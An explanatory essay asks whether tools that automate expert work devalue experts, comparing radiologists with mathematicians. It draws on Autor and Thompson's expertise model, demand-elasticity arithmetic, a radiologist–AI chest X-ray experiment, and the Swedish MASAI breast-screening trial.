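# Do tools that automate expert work devalue the expert? Doctors and mathematicians compared

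## What the comparison claims and how a tool can change an expert's value

Mathematicians teach, and they find and prove new results. Language models, AI systems trained on text that can answer questions and write proofs, now do a large share of the finding and proving. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counted the famous open problems solved each year since 2015. About three a year were solved up to 2025, none with AI, and thirteen in 2026, all with AI. One of the thirteen was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had gone unproved since the nineteenth century. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's model Claude.

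Medicine looks like an encouraging precedent for mathematicians. Doctors have depended for decades on costly machines, from CT scanners, which use X-rays to make cross-sectional images of the body, to surgical robots. Yet they still earn high incomes and train for longer than almost anyone. The argument is that if these machines did not devalue doctors, a machine that writes proofs need not devalue mathematicians.

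### Who makes the comparison

Mathematicians who defend their profession in print mostly use examples other than doctors. In the dialogue *The Dialectical Theorem*, Koberda and Kontorovich (2026) begin by granting their opponents the worst case, which they call the Solved Axiom: AI alone can solve any problem that a human working with AI can solve. They argue that demand for human experts would survive even then, because students will still want to learn deep mathematics, which is one of the best ways to learn to think, and will want to learn it from people who understand it. Their comparisons are with chess, with children who still learn times tables although calculators exist, and with forklift trucks, but not with doctors. Near the end, Koberda states the economic idea that the medical comparison depends on. He suggests that demand for mathematicians "need not shrink with the amount of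 labor required for any one task". Kontorovich agrees, with a reservation: "I suppose that depends on the demand function".

In another defence, *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Loh (2026) expects skilled jobs to multiply in every industry because people must stay able to steer AI systems whose inner workings nobody can read. *Math after AI* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, cites the history of mathematicians, who lived off noble patrons, law practices and teaching before states paid them for research, and chess, which thrives although computers play it better than people. But Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the age of AI*, calls the chess example "small comfort" because schools do not require children to learn chess.

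The view closest to the medical comparison is that mathematicians have always handed routine work to machines and moved on to something harder. Many of the more than twenty mathematicians interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* expressed this view in July 2026. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, expected people to supply the theories while AI fills in technical details, and to keep revising what counts as a detail. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the medal at the same congress, disagreed. He pointed out that people had said a machine that could talk would never do mathematics, and then that a machine that could win contests would never do research. He expects AI to surpass professional mathematicians very soon at everything they now do.

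Brown compares the two professions in the newspaper column *AI vs. the experts* and reaches a gloomy conclusion. He describes physicians who first saw AI as an aid, then as a partner, and now in many cases as a threat, and expects the same for lawyers, financial consultants and mathematicians. Reporting on medicine alone is often more cheerful, and its usual example is radiologists, the doctors who read scans, as in CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

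Whether the comparison holds is an open question. It depends on what happened to doctors when tools took over some of their work, and on whether AI is now taking over the same kind of work in mathematics.

Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, gives a reason to doubt the second part. CT and magnetic resonance imaging gave radiologists better pictures to interpret, whereas AI has begun to interpret them. A scanner is a *complement* to the radiologist, a tool that makes the expert's remaining work worth more, because somebody has to read the pictures. Software that reads them unaided is a *substitute*, a tool that does the expert's work. Most tools are some of each. Optimists about mathematics tend to assume that AI will be a complement. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), for example, describes AI as "another instrument through which that thinking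 grows". That may be right, but the history of scanners cannot establish it, because scanners did not make diagnoses.

### Four meanings of "value"

An expert's value can mean any of four things, which do not change together: what the expert earns per hour or per service, how many experts employers want, how much training the work requires, and how much professional standing it carries.

A task can lose its prestige without the experts who did it losing their jobs. In a 2014 book that Understanding AI quotes, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg observed that many calculations that once counted as research now earn no more praise than adding up a column of figures. Mathematicians kept their jobs and stopped calling that work mathematics. Chess shows that experts can also keep their standing after machines outperform them, but few people make a living as players, and a profession that small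 would be little comfort to most of today's mathematicians.

Usefulness doesn't guarantee pay, either. The philosophy blog post *No, AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, from Digressions & Impressions, expects expertise to be at a premium because very skilled people will have to check AI answers that nobody can trace. It adds that whether the experts will capture that value is a different question. The value might go instead to the software's owner, the hospital or the patient.

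A long apprenticeship is a burden on the person who goes through it, but it also keeps competitors out. A tool that makes the work easier to learn can therefore open a profession to more people and lower what each of them earns. Demand for the expert can then look strong when measured by the number of jobs, even though pay has fallen.

### Which tasks the tool takes away

In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson turn this last point into a model and test it on four decades of American jobs. They begin with two occupations that computers transformed. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock, compiled inventories and worked out prices. Software could do the routine work that filled both jobs, but Autor and Thompson predict opposite outcomes for them because the remaining work differs. Accounting clerks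 are left with solving problems and making decisions, which takes training, while inventory clerks are left with counting, stocking and weighing. A simple theory of automation would predict the same outcome for both, since both jobs were full of routine work.

The model places every task on a scale from 0 to 1 by how much expertise it demands, and places workers on the same scale. A worker can do every task up to their own level and none above it. The model also includes generic tasks, such as greeting a customer, which nearly anyone can do without training and which machines are assumed unable to do. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. Whoever holds the job must do everything in the bundle that a machine does not do, so only workers who can do the hardest remaining task can enter. Automation starts at 0 and climbs, and machines do everything below the level they have reached.

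Suppose an occupation's hardest task requires expertise of 0.6. With the settings Autor and Thompson use for their illustrations, the occupation contains equal amounts of expert and generic work, so before automation the worker spends half the day on each. Expert work falls to a third of the day when machines can do tasks up to 0.3, and to less than 2% when they reach 0.59. Until machines reach 0.6, some of the work still requires that level of expertise, so nobody below it can take the job. The worker gets more and more done, and the wage rises. When machines reach 0.6, anyone can do the remaining work, other workers come in, and the wage drops at once to the level of every other untrained job. Autor and Thompson prove that, in general, pay in an occupation rises with automation except at the point where machines can do its hardest task, where it falls.

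Under the model, an expert earns good pay for decades while machines improve, whether the machines will never catch up or will catch up next year. A doctor's income up to now is therefore evidence about which tasks machines have taken so far, but it gives little information about the hardest task.

Real machines do not automate tasks in a fixed order, and Autor and Thompson say that the framework allows any sequence. To apply the model to data, they use a simpler rule. If a tool removes a job's inexpert tasks, which many people can do, the remaining work demands more expertise on average, so fewer people qualify, pay rises and employment falls. If it removes the expert tasks, which few people can do without long training, more people qualify, pay falls and employment rises. These changes in pay and employment are relative to the rest of the economy.

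To test the rule, Autor and Thompson measured how expert a task is by the words people use to describe it. Specialists use a rare term when the plain version would take too long, so an uncommon word found almost entirely in one field is a sign of expertise. "Elasticity" is such a word. "Pernicious" is also uncommon, but it appears in law, literature and medicine, so it is little help in identifying the field. Autor and Thompson scored words from a standard frequency guide built on American school and college texts, averaged the scores over each task description, and then averaged the tasks in each occupation.

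The task descriptions came from two US government catalogues of occupations, one from 1977 and one from 2018. Almost all the wording had changed, so the two economists used a language model's numerical representation of meaning to match equivalent tasks. They counted 1977 tasks with no close match in 2018 as removed, and 2018 tasks with no close match in 1977 as added. File clerks, for example, lost the task of operating keypunch machines and gained the task of entering data into computer systems. The final sample covered 303 occupations, with wages and employment from 1980 and 2018.

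Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on the expertise measure paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018, and a clear relationship remains when Autor and Thompson compare occupations with similar levels of schooling. The measure underrates managers because descriptions of their work are so vague ("prepare plans"), and the researchers had to correct for plain words that are rare in print, such as "mop".

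The results for changes over time match the model's predictions. With the number of tasks held constant, when the tasks added to and removed from an occupation raised its expertise by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, wages grew by about 1.8% more than they otherwise would have and employment by about 5% less, as if fewer people were able to do the work. When an occupation's list of tasks grew by 10%, pay rose by about 3% and employment by about 14%, as if demand for its workers had increased.

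Autor and Thompson give figures for the two kinds of clerk. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Whether computers "devalued" either group depends on what the word means. Accounting clerks who kept their jobs did well, but about a third of the jobs disappeared. If hours per worker stayed the same, accounting clerks as a group earned about 5% less in 2018 than in 1980, while inventory clerks as a group earned well over twice as much, though each was paid less per hour.

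Changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the variation in wage growth that the other factors leave unexplained, so the rule describes an average tendency and is a poor forecast for any one profession. The employment result comes almost entirely from tasks that disappeared; newly added expert tasks show no clear effect on the number of jobs. Four occupations, including telephone operators and lathe operatives, shrank so drastically that Autor and Thompson report the estimates both with and without them. They acknowledge that these cases conflict with the model, which assumes that every job keeps a core of work no machine can do. Telephone operators are therefore an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who accepts the Solved Axiom.

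Autor and Thompson also concede that accounting clerks may have lost jobs because they became so productive that firms ran out of bookkeeping for them to do, and that the supply of qualified people may have had nothing to do with it. Their model excludes this explanation by assuming that cheaper output always finds enough buyers. Kontorovich's remark about the demand function leaves the possibility open outside the model.

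### How much more work a lower price brings

Economists measure the response of buyers by the *elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Call it e. Now suppose a tool changes the time an expert needs for one service, so that it takes t times as long as before; t = 0.5 means half the time. If the price follows the time, the price also becomes t times what it was. The quantity that people buy becomes t^(−e) times what it was. The expert hours wanted are the quantity multiplied by the time for each service:

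hours = t^(−e) × t = t^(1−e)

Everything depends on whether e is above or below 1.

| Elasticity (e) | Services bought when time halves | Expert hours wanted when time halves | Expert hours wanted when time falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 141% | 71% | 32% |
| 1 | 200% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 283% | 141% | 316% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a tool that halves the time a service takes cuts the hours of work demanded to 71% of their previous level, even though people buy about 40% more of the service. With an elasticity of 1.5, the same tool raises the hours demanded to 141%. A more powerful tool widens the gap between the two cases. Both the hope that AI will create more work for mathematicians and the fear that it will create less rest on this arithmetic.

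The simple formula leaves out a good deal, including the cost of the machine. If a tool halves the expert's time but adds a cost equal to a quarter of the old price, the price falls by a quarter instead of a half. At an elasticity of 1.5, people then buy 54% more of the service, and demand for expert hours falls to 77% of its old level, whereas the simple formula predicts a rise.

The price may not fall when the work gets quicker. Insurers and governments set many medical fees, which can stay the same for years. If a tool halves the time a procedure takes but the fee doesn't change, patients have no new reason to buy more, so the hours wanted halve and each remaining hour earns twice as much. The formula fits mathematics even less well, since hardly anyone buys theorems by the hour. Universities pay salaries, mostly for a mixture of teaching and research, and nobody has a good estimate of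 how many more theorems the world would want if they were cheaper.

The elasticity of demand for a service can also change. A lower price may increase demand for an operation a lot while many people cannot afford it, but hardly at all once everyone who needs it has had it, because patients need an operation such as an appendectomy only once. A new tool can also improve a service or make a new one possible, and people then buy more at the same price. Scanners did this by letting doctors see things that no amount of cheap labour could have shown them. A formula based only on time and price leaves out this gain.

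The calculation also assumes that the same experts work the hours. If the tool has taken over the expert tasks, the extra work may go to people with less training, such as nurses instead of doctors. Even if the experts keep the work, demand for more hours need not lead to more experts being hired. Where a profession limits its own numbers through licences and training places, extra demand may lead to higher pay and longer queues.

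The formula fails when t reaches zero. With e above 1, demand for expert hours grows without limit as t shrinks towards zero, but at zero the service uses no expert hours, however many people buy it. The Solved Axiom sets t to zero for proving theorems, so Koberda and Kontorovich have to look for demand in students' wish to understand mathematics and to learn it from someone who understands it.

### More to learn, or less practice

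Tools affect training in two opposite ways. The economist Benjamin Jones described one in 2009, which he called the *burden of knowledge*. Every discovery adds to what the next generation must learn before it can discover anything itself. Newcomers cope by studying longer, specializing more narrowly and working in teams. Jones found signs of all three among inventors. Over time, they were older at their first invention, kept to narrower fields and worked in larger teams.

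A tool that produces knowledge adds to this burden. Wu describes how CT and MRI required radiologists to learn anatomy in cross-section, although some of the older skill of reading plain X-rays mattered less afterwards. In mathematics the new material can be enormous. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a program that checks proofs written in its formal language. Pagel reports that no human has read those lines, and that Alpöge estimates a version for human readers would exceed 250,000 pages. AI can also reduce the burden. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, told Understanding AI that finding a technique from an unfamiliar field used to mean facing a 500-page textbook that might not help, and that AI now directs him to the results he needs.

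The opposite force acts on practice. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill a person once had, because a tool now does the work. *Never-skilling* is a trainee's failure to acquire a skill in the first place, because a tool was doing the work from the start. A surgeon who has operated by hand for twenty years and then switches to a robot risks the first, and a resident who has only ever used the robot risks the second. (Residency is the period of supervised hospital training after medical school; a fellowship adds further years for a subspecialty.)

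Both make it harder to catch a machine's mistakes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgement would have been better. It is most dangerous in people who have little judgement of their own. Wu's rule for radiology trainees is that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

Kontorovich uses a forklift analogy to explain to his students the difference between good and bad uses of language models. Using a forklift to load a truck is sensible, but using one to lift a barbell at the gym defeats the purpose of the exercise, as does having a language model do one's homework. He thinks students can easily tell which they are doing. Koberda, who distinguishes "premature" from "productive" cognitive offloading, is less sure. He suspects that telling them apart is a skill that comes with advanced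 training. If he is right, beginners are the least able to judge when not to use the tool.

Autor and Thompson's model doesn't account for this problem because it takes the supply of expertise as given. The worker at 0.6 in the example above keeps the job and the pay as long as a little work at that level remains. But that worker may well have reached 0.6 by spending years on tasks at 0.2 and 0.3, which the machines now do.

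## Radiologists, scanners and software that reads scans

Radiologists have worked with both machines that make images and software that interprets them. Hospitals began buying CT scanners in the 1970s and MRI machines in the 1980s. Software that does some of the interpreting has been sold since the 1990s, and a far more accurate generation, trained on large collections of labelled scans, arrived in the late 2010s.

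### What the scanners added

A plain X-ray flattens the chest into a single picture, in which a rib can hide a tumour. A CT scan shows the body as a stack of slices, so the tumour becomes visible, but somebody has to look through them all. CT made the radiologist's opinion more useful to other doctors because it rested on better evidence.

The CT scanner also unsettled authority inside the department. Technologists, who position patients and operate the scanners, train for much less time than radiologists. With the older X-ray equipment, radiologists knew the technologists' work as well as their own and gave the orders. The sociologist Stephen Barley studied two hospitals as they installed identical CT scanners, and published the results in 1986 as *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring*.

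In one hospital, the technologists had more experience of CT than most of the radiologists. The radiologists' questions exposed how little they knew, and the technologists had to teach their superiors tactfully. To avoid the embarrassment, the radiologists stayed away from the scanner and left routine decisions to the technologists. In the other hospital, radiologists who knew CT well gave detailed orders to technologists who didn't, and kept many more of the decisions. The podcast Talking About Organizations, which discusses classic management research, attributes the eventual loss of control to the radiologists' ignorance of the equipment. *Same technology, different outcome?*, a later re-analysis of Barley's data, reports that several other studies have also found that the same technology had very different consequences in similar workplaces.

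Barley studied authority and did not measure income. But the radiologists who gave up control of the machine by withdrawing from the scanner room still made the diagnoses, and every extra scan needed a radiologist's report.

Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes how doctors ordered more scans after hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT. The typical wait for an X-ray report on an emergency patient who had gone home fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors responded by ordering more scans, and hospitals did not lay off radiologists. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional trauma cases, became a common choice, and imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

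Mousa calls this elastic demand, but the numbers don't establish an elasticity above 1, the level above which a faster tool creates more work for the expert. If the time needed for a CT scan halved everywhere, as it did in Vancouver, 60% more scans would take about 80% of the old hours. For plain X-rays, where the speed gain was smaller, the same growth would take about 26% more hours. The total depends on the mix of CT scans and X-rays, and on how much of the growth came from better scanners rather than shorter waits.

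More kinds of image also meant more to learn, as Jones's burden of knowledge would predict. Radiology training in the United States now often lasts five or six years. Imaging also made a new subspecialty possible, interventional radiology, whose doctors treat patients with needles and thin tubes while watching live pictures. Hospitals want more of these subspecialists than they can find. In 2026 they offered new medical graduates 70 places to train in it from the start, up from 52 the year before, and filled 66, according to AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site. A second route, for doctors who have already trained in diagnostic radiology, filled only 83 of its 141 places, according to the *2026 Radiology MRS Report* (2026) from the NRMP, which matches American doctors to training posts.

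### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down, and thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most.

The economist Joshua Gans was there and recalls that neither of the two AI researchers sharing the stage with Hinton objected. Gans separates Hinton's forecast from his advice. In his view, Hinton was well qualified to predict that software would take over the diagnostic task. But the advice to stop training radiologists depended on what else they do and on how hospitals and regulators would behave, and Hinton had no special knowledge of either.

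In May 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* that his prediction about AI replacing radiologists had been too broad, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as expecting AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

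Even if the forecast proves right, the advice was bad for the people who might have taken it, because a doctor who started radiology training in 2016 would have finished in about 2022, during a shortage of radiologists.

### Jobs, pay and training places since 2016

The number of practising radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, 2026). Employers were advertising 7,469 posts in May 2026, and 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Radiologists' average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has expanded its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400 (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). Hospitals offered a record 1,478 radiology training places in March 2026, 5%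 more than the year before (Radiology Business, *Match Day 2026*, 2026).

But fewer people applied for those places. Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of replacing radiologists may put medical students off the specialty. If she is right, forecasts like Hinton's have helped create the shortage that now keeps pay high.

The rise in pay looks smaller after accounting for inflation and workload. Mousa puts average income at $520,000 in 2025, using a slightly earlier figure, and says it had risen 48% since 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so purchasing power rose by only about a tenth. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, about three times as fast per year as the number of radiologists, so each radiologist now reads more scans. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez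 that the number of studies per radiologist keeps going up while the payment for each keeps going down. Radiologists have gained value since 2016 as measured by demand for them and their yearly income, but if Chang is right, they have lost some as measured by pay per service.

### Why demand held, and whether it will

Demand may have held because something about the job resists automation, or because hospitals have been slow to adopt the software. The second explanation is plausible. *Some of the AI techniques are so good* (Perrone, 2024) reported an estimate that 2% of American radiology practices used AI. Another estimate that year found that 48% of radiologists used it in some way. Roughly half use it now, though much of this use is light. Radiologists told CNN that they use AI to decide which scans to read first, improve image quality and help summarize reports.

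Gans takes comfort from the survival of radiology, because it looked like the job most exposed to AI. But its survival is reassuring only if radiologists have already faced software that does their work. Software that sorts the waiting list doesn't show what happens to them when software reads the scans.

The most durable explanation for the demand is that reading scans is only part of the job. A study of radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. Software could still reduce the demand for radiologists, but this other work limits how far. If software took over all the reading and the other work stayed the same, 64% of the hours would remain, and imaging volume would have to grow by 56% to keep every radiologist busy.

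The figure also describes hospital staff. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely, read images all day and hardly ever meet a patient. Chang's old job fits that description. He read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, which is less than five minutes each even if the shift lasted twelve hours. Radiologists like these would have much less other work left if software read the scans. The remaining work may not stay with radiologists either. Gans and his co-authors wrote in *Prediction Machines*, their book on the economics of AI, that people would still have to choose the scan, interpret the machine's output and sometimes overrule it, but that other specialists might be better placed to do so.

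Another explanation is that the tools are narrow. Most radiology models in 2025 detected one finding in one type of scan, such as nodules in a chest CT, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them for a day's work. Tools for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer made up about 60% of the total but covered a minority of the scans that American radiologists read. Accuracy could also fall by as much as 20 percentage points when hospitals used a model on patients from outside the place where it was developed.

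The narrowness of the tools explains the past decade well, but that explanation is quickly losing force and will explain little of the next decade. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared chest X-ray software that detects and locates several kinds of abnormality, including lung nodules and collapsed lungs. It is one of the first such products built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, according to Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*. In June the agency had given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but is not permission to sell, to a feature from the company Aidoc that would draft chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings, according to Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*.

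Growth in the number of scans has protected radiologists too. That growth came mostly from an ageing population and wider health insurance coverage in America, not from AI. At the recent pace of about 3% a year, the number of scans takes more than twenty years to double, so it can offset a slow rise in productivity but not a sudden one. If software halved the time per scan over two decades, demand for radiologists would hardly change, but if it did so in three years, there would be too many of them unless the lower cost greatly increased demand for scans.

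The Mayo Clinic uses AI and still hires radiologists. One of them helped build an AI tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). But a famous hospital can grow by attracting patients from other hospitals, which the profession as a whole cannot do.

Finally, a doctor has to sign the report. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Every scan therefore needs some of an expert's time, however good the software gets. This requirement can also cancel the savings from the software, because a radiologist who may have to answer for an error will check everything. Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania compares such software to a passenger who keeps pointing things out to the driver.

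A rule is also the easiest of these protections to remove. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." Rules are the main obstacle for hospital leaders who think like him. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, a reply from an AI vendor's side, argues that the technology isn't ready to meaningfully replace radiologists. The reply deserves some weight because a company that sells AI has little reason to understate what AI can do, although such companies also depend on radiologists as customers.

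### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when radiologists use a capable tool. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists examined chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's hospitals.

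Each radiologist worked under four conditions, seeing the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with AI predictions, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The predictions came from CheXpert, an algorithm trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. CheXpert uses only the picture and gives a probability for each abnormality. The radiologists gave their own probabilities by moving a slider and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. In one version of the experiment, the same radiologist read the same patient's X-ray under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to reduce the effect of memory.

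Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York to assess every case. They averaged the radiologists' probabilities and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with this panel.

The AI on its own was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition receives a higher probability of having it than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85. A statistical formula that optimally combined each radiologist's judgement with the AI's scored 0.88, so the radiologists knew things that the AI didn't.

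Showing radiologists CheXpert's predictions did not improve their average accuracy, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions and they took slightly longer over each case. Clinical history, which CheXpert lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with AI assistance when the AI put the probability of a condition close to zero, and worse when it put the probability in the middle of the range. AI assistance also helped radiologists who were undecided and hurt those who had already confidently and correctly ruled a condition out.

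Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. In simplified form:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds before)

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction would be for a patient with the condition than for one without it. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have b = 1 (the weight on the AI's evidence) and d = 1 (the weight on their own assessment). The radiologists' estimated values were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance that the condition is present, and the AI's prediction is nine times more likely for a patient with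 the condition than for one without it. The correct probability is then 90%, but a radiologist with b = 0.26 would estimate about 64%.

Underweighting the AI's prediction is the reverse of automation bias, and by itself it would only waste some of the help. Agarwal and colleagues prove that radiologists who make no other mistake never do worse on average with the AI than without it. The harm comes from a second error, because radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same image.

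Suppose a radiologist finds an X-ray suspicious and puts the chance of disease at 60%, while the AI gives 30%. The AI usually gives a much higher number for an X-ray this suspicious, so its prediction is reassuring and the radiologist should lower the estimate. But 30% is also higher than the AI gives for most patients, and a radiologist who considers only that would take it as a mild warning and raise the estimate. In the data, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

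In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), David Autor, co-author of the expertise model in the first section, and James Manyika of Google blame the tool's design. They argue that CheXpert was built to read scans like a radiologist, not to work with one, so a radiologist who disagreed with it could only accept or reject its number. They overstate the result when they write that the radiologists' accuracy declined with the tool, because on average it did not change. Their proposal to build more collaborative tools may still be right, but this experiment tested only one kind of tool.

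Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, makes the usual case for keeping a person involved. Even if software finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%, he told Knowable Magazine, the radiologist will catch some that the software misses. The score of 0.88 for the ideal combination supports him in principle. But the person has to know when to overrule the software, and the radiologists in the experiment often got this wrong.

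Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is usually better to divide cases between radiologists and AI than to have them work on the same case. They assumed a radiologist costs $10 per case and the AI costs nothing, and worked out who should handle each X-ray for different costs of a missed diagnosis. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. Even if a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should handle only about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction, and the AI should decide the rest alone. The division with the fewest costly errors would also save $4.90 per case compared with having radiologists read everything.

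These figures concern a single condition, a cloudy area in the lung, while real reports have to cover everything visible in the X-ray. Still, they show how an accurate tool could reduce demand for experts without completely replacing any of them. If radiologists needed to read only half of the X-rays, the number taken would have to double to keep them as busy as before. Agarwal and colleagues point out that AI may substitute for radiologists on individual cases and still complement their job as a whole.

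Changes since the experiment mostly favour the AI. One of the trials ran from January to May 2022, according to its registration (Agarwal 2023, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*), and the researchers used an algorithm published in 2019. A newer system that could also read the clinical history would remove one of the radiologists' advantages. But the participants had only a short introduction to CheXpert, including fifty example patients, and might use such a tool better with practice. The researchers calculate that many more cases would go to radiologists working with the AI if they combined the two sources of evidence correctly. Hospitals have done little to teach this so far. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, more than a quarter of physicians said they had received no training about AI.

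### Software that reports without a radiologist

In 2022 European regulators approved software from the company Oxipit that reports on healthy-looking chest X-rays without a radiologist. Some European hospitals had backlogs of several months because they were short of radiologists.

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received a CE certificate, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, for software that closes some breast-screening cases by itself. Constantin (2026) explains in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the software reports the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist looking at them. At least one radiologist reads each of the rest. The certificate covers only organized screening programmes, so it excludes women who have symptoms. Vara's best-known study tested a different way of using the software, so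 it is only indirect evidence for this one.

American rules are stricter. The FDA lets makers of assistive software show that it performs as well as products already on sale, but software that works alone must also reliably reject any image it cannot handle. Mousa's example of a tool that has met this standard is IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. It accepts only adults with no earlier diagnosis of the condition, and must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. In radiology, the newest American products under review still leave the final decision to a doctor. In November 2026 a second company, Harrison.ai, announced that its software for drafting radiology reports had received breakthrough status (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

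Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so software could eventually close a very large share of cases. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, so each case the software closes saves two readings. If the remaining cases are harder, Autor and Thompson's rule predicts better pay for the radiologists who can read them, but fewer jobs. Neither effect is likely to be visible soon, because screening programmes are inviting more age groups while the number of available radiologists is shrinking.

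## Breast screening with fewer human readers

In breast screening, researchers can count the expert hours a tool removes. Every woman gets a standard set of mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and a radiologist decides whether to call her back for more tests.

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's mammograms, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026). In Germany, the two work independently, and if either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist before recalling the woman. The second reader catches some cancers that the first misses.

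Triage software scores each woman's mammograms for risk before a radiologist reads them. One radiologist reads those with low scores, and two still read those with high scores.

### The Swedish trial

In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to this arrangement or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported how many cancers the radiologists found and how much reading they did in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

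The software, Transpara, gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read almost all the rest. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas on the images. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after reading the images themselves. They made every decision about whom to recall.

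| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer (false positives) | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using the software did 44% fewer readings than under double reading and found 29% more cancers. They did about 180 readings for each cancer found, compared with about 420 under double reading. The number of false positives barely changed.

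Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some never do. The other 53 were invasive, and this increase came mainly from small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless.

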